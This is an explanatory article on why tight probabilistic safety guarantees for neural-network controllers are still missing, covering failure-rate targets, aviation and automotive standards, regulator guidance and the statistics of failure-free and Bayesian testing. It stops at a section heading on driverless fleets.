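# Why tight probabilistic safety guarantees for learned control systems are still missing in practice

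## What would a tight probabilistic safety guarantee say?

A learned control system is a machine controlled at least partly by a model trained on data, usually a neural network. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, surgical robots and warehouse arms. A probabilistic safety guarantee for such a machine is a proven upper limit on how often it will fail dangerously, such as "at most once in a million trips". Researchers working on these guarantees take the idea of a failure rate from reliability engineering and their proof methods from control theory and formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

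Safety engineers already set numerical limits on failure for aircraft and industrial plant, and they would like to do the same for neural networks. Networks fit this practice badly because nobody writes down the rules they follow. Training adjusts a network's weights, often millions of them, until its outputs look right on the training data. An engineer who reads those weights learns very little about how the network will respond to situations outside that data.

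### The machine and the loop

This example of a delivery drone landing is invented, with round numbers, so that very different methods can be applied to the same task. Sensors measure the drone's height, speed, tilt and position over the landing pad. Ten times a second, a neural network, the controller, receives these measurements and sets the power of each rotor. The rotors and the wind then move the drone, and the sensors measure its new state. A landing lasts 60 seconds, so it takes 600 control decisions. The landing counts as a failure if the drone ever enters an unsafe state, such as being tipped too far over or about to hit the ground too fast. The target is one failure per million landings.

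The controller and the machine form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the controller receives next. A slightly wrong rotor command at decision 40 tilts the drone and carries it sideways, and by decision 60 the network may be working from measurements unlike anything in its training data. But the next few commands often compensate for a bad one, and no harm follows. An engineer therefore cannot calculate the drone's failure rate by counting the network's wrong answers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a 2026 paper, faces the same difficulty in repairing unsafe controllers, because the decision that needs correcting may come several steps before the visible violation.

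### Failure probability, and what has to come with it

The failure probability is the chance that the system enters an unsafe state during a stated task or time. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as an average over scenarios. Each scenario x, here one whole landing, is drawn from the distribution P(x; φ, π), where φ stands for the behaviour of the machine and π for that of its surroundings. A scenario scores 1 if it turns out unsafe and 0 if it does not, and the failure probability is the average score over the distribution. Retraining the network or fitting heavier rotors changes φ, and moving the drone to a windier city changes π, so a neural network has no failure probability apart from the machine and surroundings in which it operates.

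A certified bound is an upper limit on the probability of failure, shown to hold under stated assumptions. For the drone, a complete bound might be that, with 95% confidence, this airframe with this version of the network enters an unsafe state in at most one in a million 60-second landings, given the mix of conditions recorded at these sites. The bound specifies a system, a distribution of conditions, a time horizon and a confidence level, and the one-in-a-million figure has no definite meaning if any of these is missing.

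Engineers call the distribution the operating profile. It describes the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose the drone fails once in ten million landings in calm air and once in ten thousand in gusts. If 1% of landings are gusty, the overall rate is about 1.1 failures per million, close to the target. If 20% are gusty, it is about 20 per million, with the same drone and the same software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even with ordinary programs, people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

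The horizon is the length of time, or the number of control steps, that a guarantee covers. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, includes a horizon by defining reliability as the probability of performing as required for a given time interval under given conditions. A bound of one in a million per control decision doesn't guarantee that the drone meets its target, because over the 600 decisions in a landing the risks can add up to 600 in a million, or one landing in about 1,700. The choice of unit is partly a judgment about when the danger is greatest. Littlewood and Strigini suggested a rate per flight for flight-control electronics, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing and an hourly rate would spread them over the hours of cruising.

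A bound computed from data comes with a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a true bound if it were repeated on fresh data. If a hundred teams each tested the same drone and computed a 95% bound, on average at least 95 of them would get a true bound, and the rest would have no way of knowing that theirs was false. A formula from He and colleagues covers the simplest case. After N independent runs without a failure, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For 300 landings without a failure, the bound is 0.23% at 50% confidence, 1.0% at 95%, and 2.3% at 99.9%. A manufacturer that leaves out the confidence level could quote any of these bounds.

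Guarantees of this form did not originate with neural networks. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gave software testers a model statement for the end of a test campaign, in which the tester claims, with a stated confidence, that the probability of 1,000 hours of processor time without failure "in a probabilistically defined environment" is at least 0.995. This statement has all the parts of a guarantee, and it shows how strongly the probability of failure depends on the time horizon. If failures arrive at a constant rate, 0.995 over 1,000 hours implies a failure probability of about five in a million over one hour and nearly 40% over 100,000 hours.

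### How close to the truth

A bound can be complete and correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose the drone fails once in a million landings, and a proof shows only that it fails at most once in a hundred. An operator with 1,000 landings a day could expect one failure every 1,000 days, but the proof is equally consistent with ten failures a day, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to let the drone land near people. The same proof would hold for a drone that fails ten thousand times as often, and making the network ten times safer would not necessarily improve the bound.

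A natural measure of tightness is the certified bound divided by the true failure probability. A tight bound has a ratio close to 1, while the bound above has a ratio of 10,000. A vacuous bound is valid but too weak to inform any decision, such as "fails at most 60% of the time". A tight bound does not imply a safe system. A bound of 2.1% on a drone that fails in 2% of landings is very tight, but that failure rate is a good reason to ground the drone.

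How tight a bound needs to be depends on how far the machine's true failure rate is below the target. If the drone actually failed once in ten million landings, a bound ten times too high would still meet the target of one in a million. If it failed exactly once in a million landings, only a perfect bound would do. Designers can in principle make a loose bound sufficient by building a much safer machine than they need, but a bound 10,000 times too high would require a drone that fails once in ten billion landings.

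The true failure probability is unknown, so researchers usually compare the bound with an estimate from simulation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained neural controllers for mathematical models with random disturbances and proved that each would reach its goal and avoid the unsafe region with probability at least 0.95. In simulation, every controller succeeded on every run. The gap between the certified failure bound of 5% and the observed failure rate of zero does not show how tight a bound the method could prove, because the 0.95 was a threshold chosen in advance, not the result of a search for the highest provable probability. Zero failures in a finite number of runs also do not determine the true probability. Published comparisons of this sort give a rough idea of tightness and seldom a ratio.

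### Three kinds of statement

Papers on learned controllers use the word "guarantee" for claims whose assumptions differ in important ways.

**"No failure from any state in this set."** This is a deterministic guarantee, with no probabilities. A common way to get one is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. For the drone, an engineer might start with every combination of height between 20 and 22 metres and speed below one metre per second, with wind of up to eight metres per second from any direction. A program passes that whole set through the network and then through the equations of motion to get a set containing every state possible a tenth of a second later. It repeats this step 600 times. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the program uses larger, simpler shapes that contain them. If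 none of the shapes touches the unsafe region, no landing that begins in the starting set can fail. If one does touch it, the result is inconclusive, because the contact may lie in the extra space that the simpler shape added.

The deterministic guarantee assumes that the equations describe the drone to within a stated error, and that the start, the wind and the sensor errors stay within their limits. Its advantage is that it needs no operating profile, but estimating how often the real drone will fail does require one. The proof rules out failures only when its assumptions hold. If the wind exceeds its limit of eight metres per second on one landing in a thousand, and the engineer knows nothing more about those landings, the proof supports a failure bound of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the target.

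**"Failure probability at most p in this mathematical model."** Here the engineer replaces the hard limit on the wind with a probability distribution and proves a bound on the chance of failure under it, as *Training with Hard Constraints* did. This model-based bound needs no confidence level because it is calculated without samples. But the distribution must be right, including in the tail, where the rare dangerous events are. As a crude example, suppose the drone fails only when the strongest gust of a landing is more than 9.5 metres per second above the average for such gusts, and the model treats the strength of that gust as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The model then gives one failure per million landings. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the figure is nearly eight per million, and a 10% error of this kind could easily go undetected in a season of weather records.

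Good models are also hard to obtain. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe that models of real systems are often unavailable, and that those that exist tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use. An engineer can instead fit a model to measurements, but the mismatch between the fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify.

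**"At most p with 95% confidence, given these samples."** A sample-based bound starts from observed runs, like the 300 clean landings above. It can be calculated without equations of motion or the controller's inner workings, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to a large neural network. It usually assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the operating profile, and that the system stays the same afterwards. Independence is easily lost when runs share conditions such as weather, and in that respect 300 landings on one breezy afternoon are closer to one sample than to 300. Samari and colleagues add that collecting an independent run for every sample is slow, costly and disruptive on real equipment, so these methods mostly suit simulators. However, a bound calculated from simulated landings applies only to the simulated drone.

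A sample-based bound involves two probabilities. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states the stronger form: with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the next run stays within the predicted limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Here β limits the chance that unrepresentative test data make the guarantee fail, and δ limits the chance that the next run exceeds the predicted limit when the guarantee holds. A weaker form averages over both the data and the next run, so it holds across many repetitions of collecting data and running the system, but need not hold for the one set of data that the engineer has.

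Some guarantees combine these kinds and therefore depend on the assumptions of both. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses samples to bound what can happen in a single step, then applies that result repeatedly along the system's path, as model-based proofs do. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The result is "probably" correct because the samples might be unrepresentative, and "approximately" correct because it allows a small chance of violation.

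He and colleagues show that the real failure probability is below a target if the sum of four quantities is below it: the failure rate observed in simulation, the statistical error from running only finitely many simulations, the error from differences between the simulated machine and the real one, and the error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. For the drone, this sum must be below one in a million. More computing time reduces the statistical error but not the last two errors. If the engineer can show only that the simulated drone's failure probability is within one in ten thousand of the real drone's, the certified total cannot go below one in ten thousand, even after a billion simulated landings without a failure.

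*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees were missing. For the landing example, such a method would have to give a bound that is within a small factor of the true value and valid for the real drone, at a cost that a development programme could afford. Each of these requirements can be met separately, at least for some systems, but no existing method meets all three at once.

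## What failure rates does safety engineering ask for?

The target of one failure per million in the landing example is invented, but real targets take the same form. Engineers require failures with worse consequences to be rarer.

In civil aviation, a safety assessment lists the ways an aircraft's functions can fail, called failure conditions, and grades each by its worst credible effect. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. A catastrophic one would probably destroy the aircraft. Each grade has a limit on its average probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the limit for minor conditions as one in a thousand per flight hour. For large passenger aircraft, the limit becomes a hundred times lower with each more severe grade.

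| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) derive the last figure from accident history. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The figure is therefore a limit for a single failure condition, and it depends on a round-number guess at how many there are.

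Outside aviation, the general standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the standard's failure limits on two scales: per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for functions that run continuously.

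| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

How strict the drone's target is depends on the scale. If each landing counts as a demand, one failure per million is a hundred times stricter than SIL 4. But the controller issues commands ten times a second, so the hourly scale fits it better. If the drone lands three times per flight hour, the target becomes three failures per million hours, which meets SIL 1 but not SIL 2. That is 3,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic condition on an airliner, so a method that cannot prove the drone's target could not prove the airliner's either.

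Cars have two safety standards, because a car can be dangerous with or without a fault. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a steering computer that crashes, and grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. O'Brien, an engineer at the certification company exida, says a higher level means stricter design and validation work and a lower probability of hardware failure, so the number applies to hardware here too. ISO 21448 covers what Bensalem and colleagues call functional insufficiencies, where every part works as built but the design isn't good enough. One example is a camera network that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual costume, and most of the errors that worry people about neural networks are of this kind. ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate, and manufacturers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and their own validation targets.

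### Dividing a target among components

Engineers have to turn a limit for a whole machine into limits for its parts. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities very nearly add when they are small. An AND gate joins failures that must happen together, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

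Suppose a landing fails if both height sensors fail, if a rotor or the battery fails, or if the network steers working hardware into an unsafe state. Each height sensor fails on 5 landings in 10,000, so both fail on 0.0005 × 0.0005 of landings, or 0.25 per million. The rotors and battery account for another 0.25 per million. The limit for the whole drone is one failure per million landings, which leaves 0.5 per million for the network, or one failure in two million landings.

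The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If dust blinds both sensors at once on one landing in 100,000, that alone adds ten failures per million landings, and improving the network cannot bring the drone back within its target.

Pai extends the calculation to a neural network in an aircraft emergency braking system. The network detects No Entry signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the crew. A missing alert is only a minor failure condition because the pilots are also watching for the signs. Pai divides the system's failure limit among its parts, which allows the learned detector to miss a sign on at most 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The detector receives 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. A network that misses the sign in 10% of images has quite an ordinary error rate. If each image is an independent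 trial, that network misses the sign in seven or more images about 5 times in 100,000, which is a quarter of the limit.

The trials are not really independent, as Pai acknowledges, because successive video frames of one sign look much alike. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the network would miss either all 12 images of a sign or none, and the same 10% error rate would make the detector miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai therefore proposes using the independent-trial model only to set the requirements, and verifying the finished detector on realistic, correlated sequences. This is sound, but it loses most of the apparent reduction in test data, because verifying a rate of 2 in 10,000 over whole sequences takes far more data than measuring a 10% error rate on single images.

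### Why software received a process instead of a number

Until recently, aviation engineers applied these limits only to hardware. Pai notes that the industry's software guidelines, DO-178C, were intentionally written to avoid failure probabilities, and that the recommended practice for fault trees excludes software errors.

Engineers can't predict when a particular rotor bearing will wear out, but they can estimate the failure rate from other bearings in service. Software also has a failure rate, because the inputs that trigger its errors turn up by chance. Many engineers still think of a software error as something to find and remove, not as something with a rate, because a program doesn't wear out and repeats the same mistake whenever it gets the same input in the same internal state. Confirming the strictest failure rates by testing software would take impossibly long.

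DO-178C therefore prescribes work in proportion to severity, using the levels in the first table. Developers write requirements for the software, refine them into more detailed ones, and write code from those. They keep records that link each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to its tests. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every branch in both directions. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. If the tests don't run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

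IEC 61508 takes a similar approach. It assigns a safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), with a corresponding failure rate, and assigns the same SIL to the software that carries out the function. Yet developers do not have to demonstrate that the software achieves that rate. They follow recommended development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, and they knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated the rate to an assessor's satisfaction.

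This substitute depends on requirements that people write and code that people can read. An engineer might require the drone to keep its tilt below 15 degrees in gusts of up to eight metres per second. A reviewer can find the lines that limit tilt in an ordinary program, but not in a trained network, where every weight contributes a little to every command and none corresponds to the tilt limit. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, describes the links between levels of requirements as broken, since the lowest level is now the learned algorithm. It also warns that analysts may be unable to list a network's failure modes, which they need for the usual failure analysis.

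Measuring test coverage fails for a simpler reason. A test of ordinary code takes only some of its branches, but a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The drone's network could pass this check after one landing in still air, without being tested in wind.

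### What regulators want from learned components

An aircraft with a neural network must still meet the failure-rate limits for the whole aircraft. Regulators have not yet settled what evidence a developer must provide about the network, and neither EASA nor the FAA has set a general failure probability for learned components.

EASA mainly wants a process, with measured performance as part of the evidence. Its March 2024 guidance further developed its earlier "learning assurance" approach, which extends the discipline of software development to collecting data, training the model and checking its results. Developers must choose performance measures, test on independent data, and give quantified bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs. Such a bound resembles a probabilistic guarantee, but it usually limits the network's average error, and the drone's failure rate also depends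 on how those errors affect the closed loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B, where failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

EASA turned this guidance into a first regulatory proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, which closed in March. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA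 (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. A drone that lands itself using reinforcement learning would fall under this draft guidance, which is the newest and least settled part of EASA's work on AI.

The FAA works case by case, agreeing with each applicant on the evidence for one product and recording it in an "issue paper". General guidance is to follow once enough projects have gone through this process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because bad advice there does little harm. It submitted the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. In 2024 the FAA expected that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might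 be possible in three to five years. It also suggested that level D may be appropriate on small drones even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, so a learned flight controller could meet the requirements for a delivery drone well before it could meet those for an airliner.

For harder cases, the FAA is exploring safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FAA's version rests on three "overarching properties": the developers have defined the right behaviour (intent), the system behaves that way (correctness), and anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up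 with the runway's centre after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy. A safety case needs evidence for each of its premises. For innocuity, which the FAA considers the largest challenge, a developer must make claims about inputs that nobody has tried.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry's counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. It is a process standard with performance thresholds. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limited the first issue to models that learn offline from labelled examples and then stay fixed, at level C or below. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a later target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a target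 of June 2027 for an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, test it, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. The specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and, like ISO 21448, leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer. Joyce, of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, sees relatively little in it that is unique to cars and says it could also apply to aerospace, rail and nuclear power.

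Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) comes closer to requiring a number. It asks developers to define performance targets for AI components in their operating context, and to show that the components meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Developers still have to find a method that can provide that confidence.

### Whether a number for software is useful

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that leaving software out of risk calculations can misdirect safety work. In one example, a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 1 in 100 and C's is 1 in 100,000. Engineers commonly enter an absurdly small failure rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹. C then appears to account for practically all the risk, so they try to improve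 C. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and backup fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is ten times as often as C. Making C perfect would then remove only about a tenth of the risk. An estimate of the program's failure rate accurate to within a factor of ten would have been enough to prevent this mistake.

Ladkin and Littlewood give a more basic reason. If a safety function must meet a failure rate and cannot work without its software, the software must meet a rate too, even if no one writes it down. They think it should be routine to demonstrate that the software meets this rate.

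They also criticize how people do this in practice. A client may present 100 million hours of failure-free logs for an operating system and expect a SIL 3 rating. The logs support that claim only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and even a small difference can invalidate it. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the logs but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will sometimes fail there despite its record. A failure rate estimated this way may be worse than no estimate, because people can mistake it for proof.

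Ashmore accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in service is evidence that the process-based approach works. Ashmore also expects that standards will not demand failure rates, because for many programs there is no practical way to estimate them.

That defence is much weaker for neural networks. Engineers can argue that a carefully developed conventional program may contain no dangerous faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could argue this for a learned model in a real application, because its failures are too easy to find. They also think a learned model is unlikely to be ultra-reliable without the kind of specifications that ordinary software has. The developer of a sign detector that misses one image in ten already knows that it makes mistakes, so can defend it only by showing how often those mistakes lead to danger. The safety argument for a network therefore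 depends more on a failure rate than the argument for ordinary software does, even though the rate is no easier to prove.

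## How much can failure-free testing prove?

The simplest way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the machine many times and count the failures. The statistical calculation is short.

### From clean runs to a bound

Suppose each landing fails with probability p, independently of the others. One landing succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n landings all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely. The engineer picks a small probability δ, such as 5%, and rules out every value of p that would make n clean landings less likely than δ. The largest remaining value satisfies

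(1 − p)^n = δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln δ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

The confidence level is 1 − δ, because a drone whose failure rate exceeds the bound has a probability below δ of completing every test without failure. The value of ln(1/δ) is about 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million landings, an engineer needs about 3 million landings without a failure. A hundred drones each making a hundred test landings a day would take 300 days, which is expensive but possible. Showing that an airliner meets its limit of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 34 years.

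The bound depends only on the number of landings. After 10,000 clean landings it is 3 in 10,000, even if the drone never fails. For a drone that really fails once in a million landings, that bound is 300 times the true rate. The test is also hard to pass. A drone that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million landings without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58 million landings.

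Automation makes this much testing practical for some software. Ashmore ran 320 test cases per second on one processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, it takes four hours to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per test is below one in a million. But each case was a single set of inputs, while a landing lasts a minute. For software that runs in real time, Ashmore converts the requirement into 4.6 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

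According to Ladkin and Littlewood, these formulas also apply only if testers detect every failure. A drone that tips too far for half a second and then recovers has failed, but an observer beside the pad may record a clean landing. A clean record also can't reveal a weakness that the tests never touched. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

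### What one failure does

The same reasoning works when some landings fail. The engineer rules out every p for which the probability of seeing so few failures is below δ. Each failure increases the total number of landings needed to keep the bound at one in a million.

| Failures observed | Landings needed, 95% confidence | Landings needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
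| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 10.0 million |

If the drone fails once in its 3 million landings, the 95% bound rises from 1.0 to 1.6 per million, and the engineer needs another 1.7 million failure-free landings to bring it back to 1.0.

If a test reveals a fault, a regulator would in practice want it fixed before testing continued. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after discussions about a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software. The design requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure to show at 99% confidence. One proposal was to fix any fault that appeared and then repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the earlier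 failure, so any system will eventually pass if people retest it often enough, even if they fix nothing.

Littlewood and Wright instead make the length of the next test depend on when the failure occurred. If it occurred on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete 5,635 demands without failure. If it occurred at the end of the first test, 2,033 are enough. This rule counts demands from before the repair as evidence about the repaired software, and it does not allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

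### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

In 1993, two researchers at NASA argued that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software at all. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must fail with probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for even one failure:

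| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The equipment is so costly that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could shorten the testing by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. Statisticians call this a reliability growth model. In one published experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and extended it to the required failure rate. For a system with ten inputs per second, like the drone's controller, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates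 assume that the trend continues exactly, far beyond any data.

Systems that rarely have to act are much easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. That helps with some emergency shutdown software, but flight controls need ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli also rejected using several independently written programs as a way around testing, because nobody can show that such programs fail independently. They disliked both of the options they saw remaining, which were to relax the requirements or to stop trying to measure reliability by experiment.

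Their argument rules out using testing to demonstrate failure rates below about one per 10 million hours, which they call ultrareliability. The drone's target is about three per million flight hours, a rate they class as moderate. Testing for that rate is slow and costly, but their argument does not rule it out.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so an even chance of surviving a further billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

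An observer with some confidence in the developers can do better, but not by much. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer had to start with a 46% probability that the system would last a million hours to end up at 50% after 1,000 hours without a failure.

Past success with a development method adds little further evidence. If a method has worked on all n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%. Few methods have even that record, since "success" here means a system that proved ultrareliable over long use.

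### Starting from prior evidence

The main reply to these arguments is that engineers usually have evidence from design reviews, analyses and simulations, which could reduce the testing they need. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. Before testing, the assessor uses the evidence to choose a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The test results then shift probability towards the rates that fit them best.

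Nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the drone meets its design goal", but not a precise probability curve over every possible failure rate. After a test with no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the prior that gives the least confidence in safety among all those consistent with these statements.

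Suppose the drone's design goal is one failure per 100 million landings, a hundred times better than the target. Before testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the drone meets this goal and makes no claim about the other 10%.

The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100 million, because a drone that only just meets the goal is the least likely of those that meet it to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 10% just above one in a million, where a drone misses the target but is still good enough to survive a long test and be mistaken for a safe one.

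The assessor now has two candidate drones, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good one. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. 
It takes 755,000 clean landings to do this, because the good drone would complete that many without a failure 99% of the time and the bad drone 47% of the time.

The prior cuts the test from 3 million landings to about 755,000, roughly a quarter as many. Zhao and colleagues found the same proportion for self-driving cars. By the ordinary formula, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, it must drive 69 million miles.

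Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. If the assessor were 95% confident at the start, the drone would need no test landings. At 10%, it would need 5.2 million, more than the ordinary formula requires. No number of failure-free landings can support a bound lower than the design goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely lower rates are. "Confidence" also now means a degree of belief about this particular drone, and that belief is only as well founded as the original 90%.

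A failure during the test is also more damaging under the conservative method than under the ordinary formula. Zhao and colleagues considered a target of one death per 243 million miles and supposed that one death occurred during the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles in total, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion. After a death, the conservative method's worst-case prior assumes that a good car is almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

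### What could justify the prior for a neural network

For a neural network, the prior needs a stated failure rate and a reason, independent of the test, to believe the system achieves it. With conventional software, the reason is sometimes that the program may contain no faults. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows the value of this argument with a fleet of a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in total. If a critical system fails on average once in a billion trips, the chance that the fleet has no failure is only 5%. If there is a 90% chance that the system has no dangerous fault, the chance of no failure is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

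Bertolino and Strigini considered such claims plausible for very simple programs that have been checked very carefully, or where a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. The assessor would still need statistics on how often similar programs, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults, and Bertolino and Strigini noted that nobody was collecting these.

A large network is complex and likely to have faults, so Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior mainly on the parts around it, such as a conventional emergency-stop system simple enough to verify by established methods. Simulations and partial proofs about the network could provide further support. The 90% for the drone would then depend mostly on a conventional component and on evidence that it can prevent accidents the network would otherwise cause. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to justify a prior strong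 enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

Informal attempts to be careful can also make the calculation go wrong. The worst prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the worst for another, such as the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic. Poor records have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows or overrides a car's planned movement. They found that if the monitor's log records errors but not whether each was a needless intervention or a missed danger, even a deliberately cautious reading can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labelling the errors is hard because when the monitor makes the car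 brake and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

### What driverless fleets have shown

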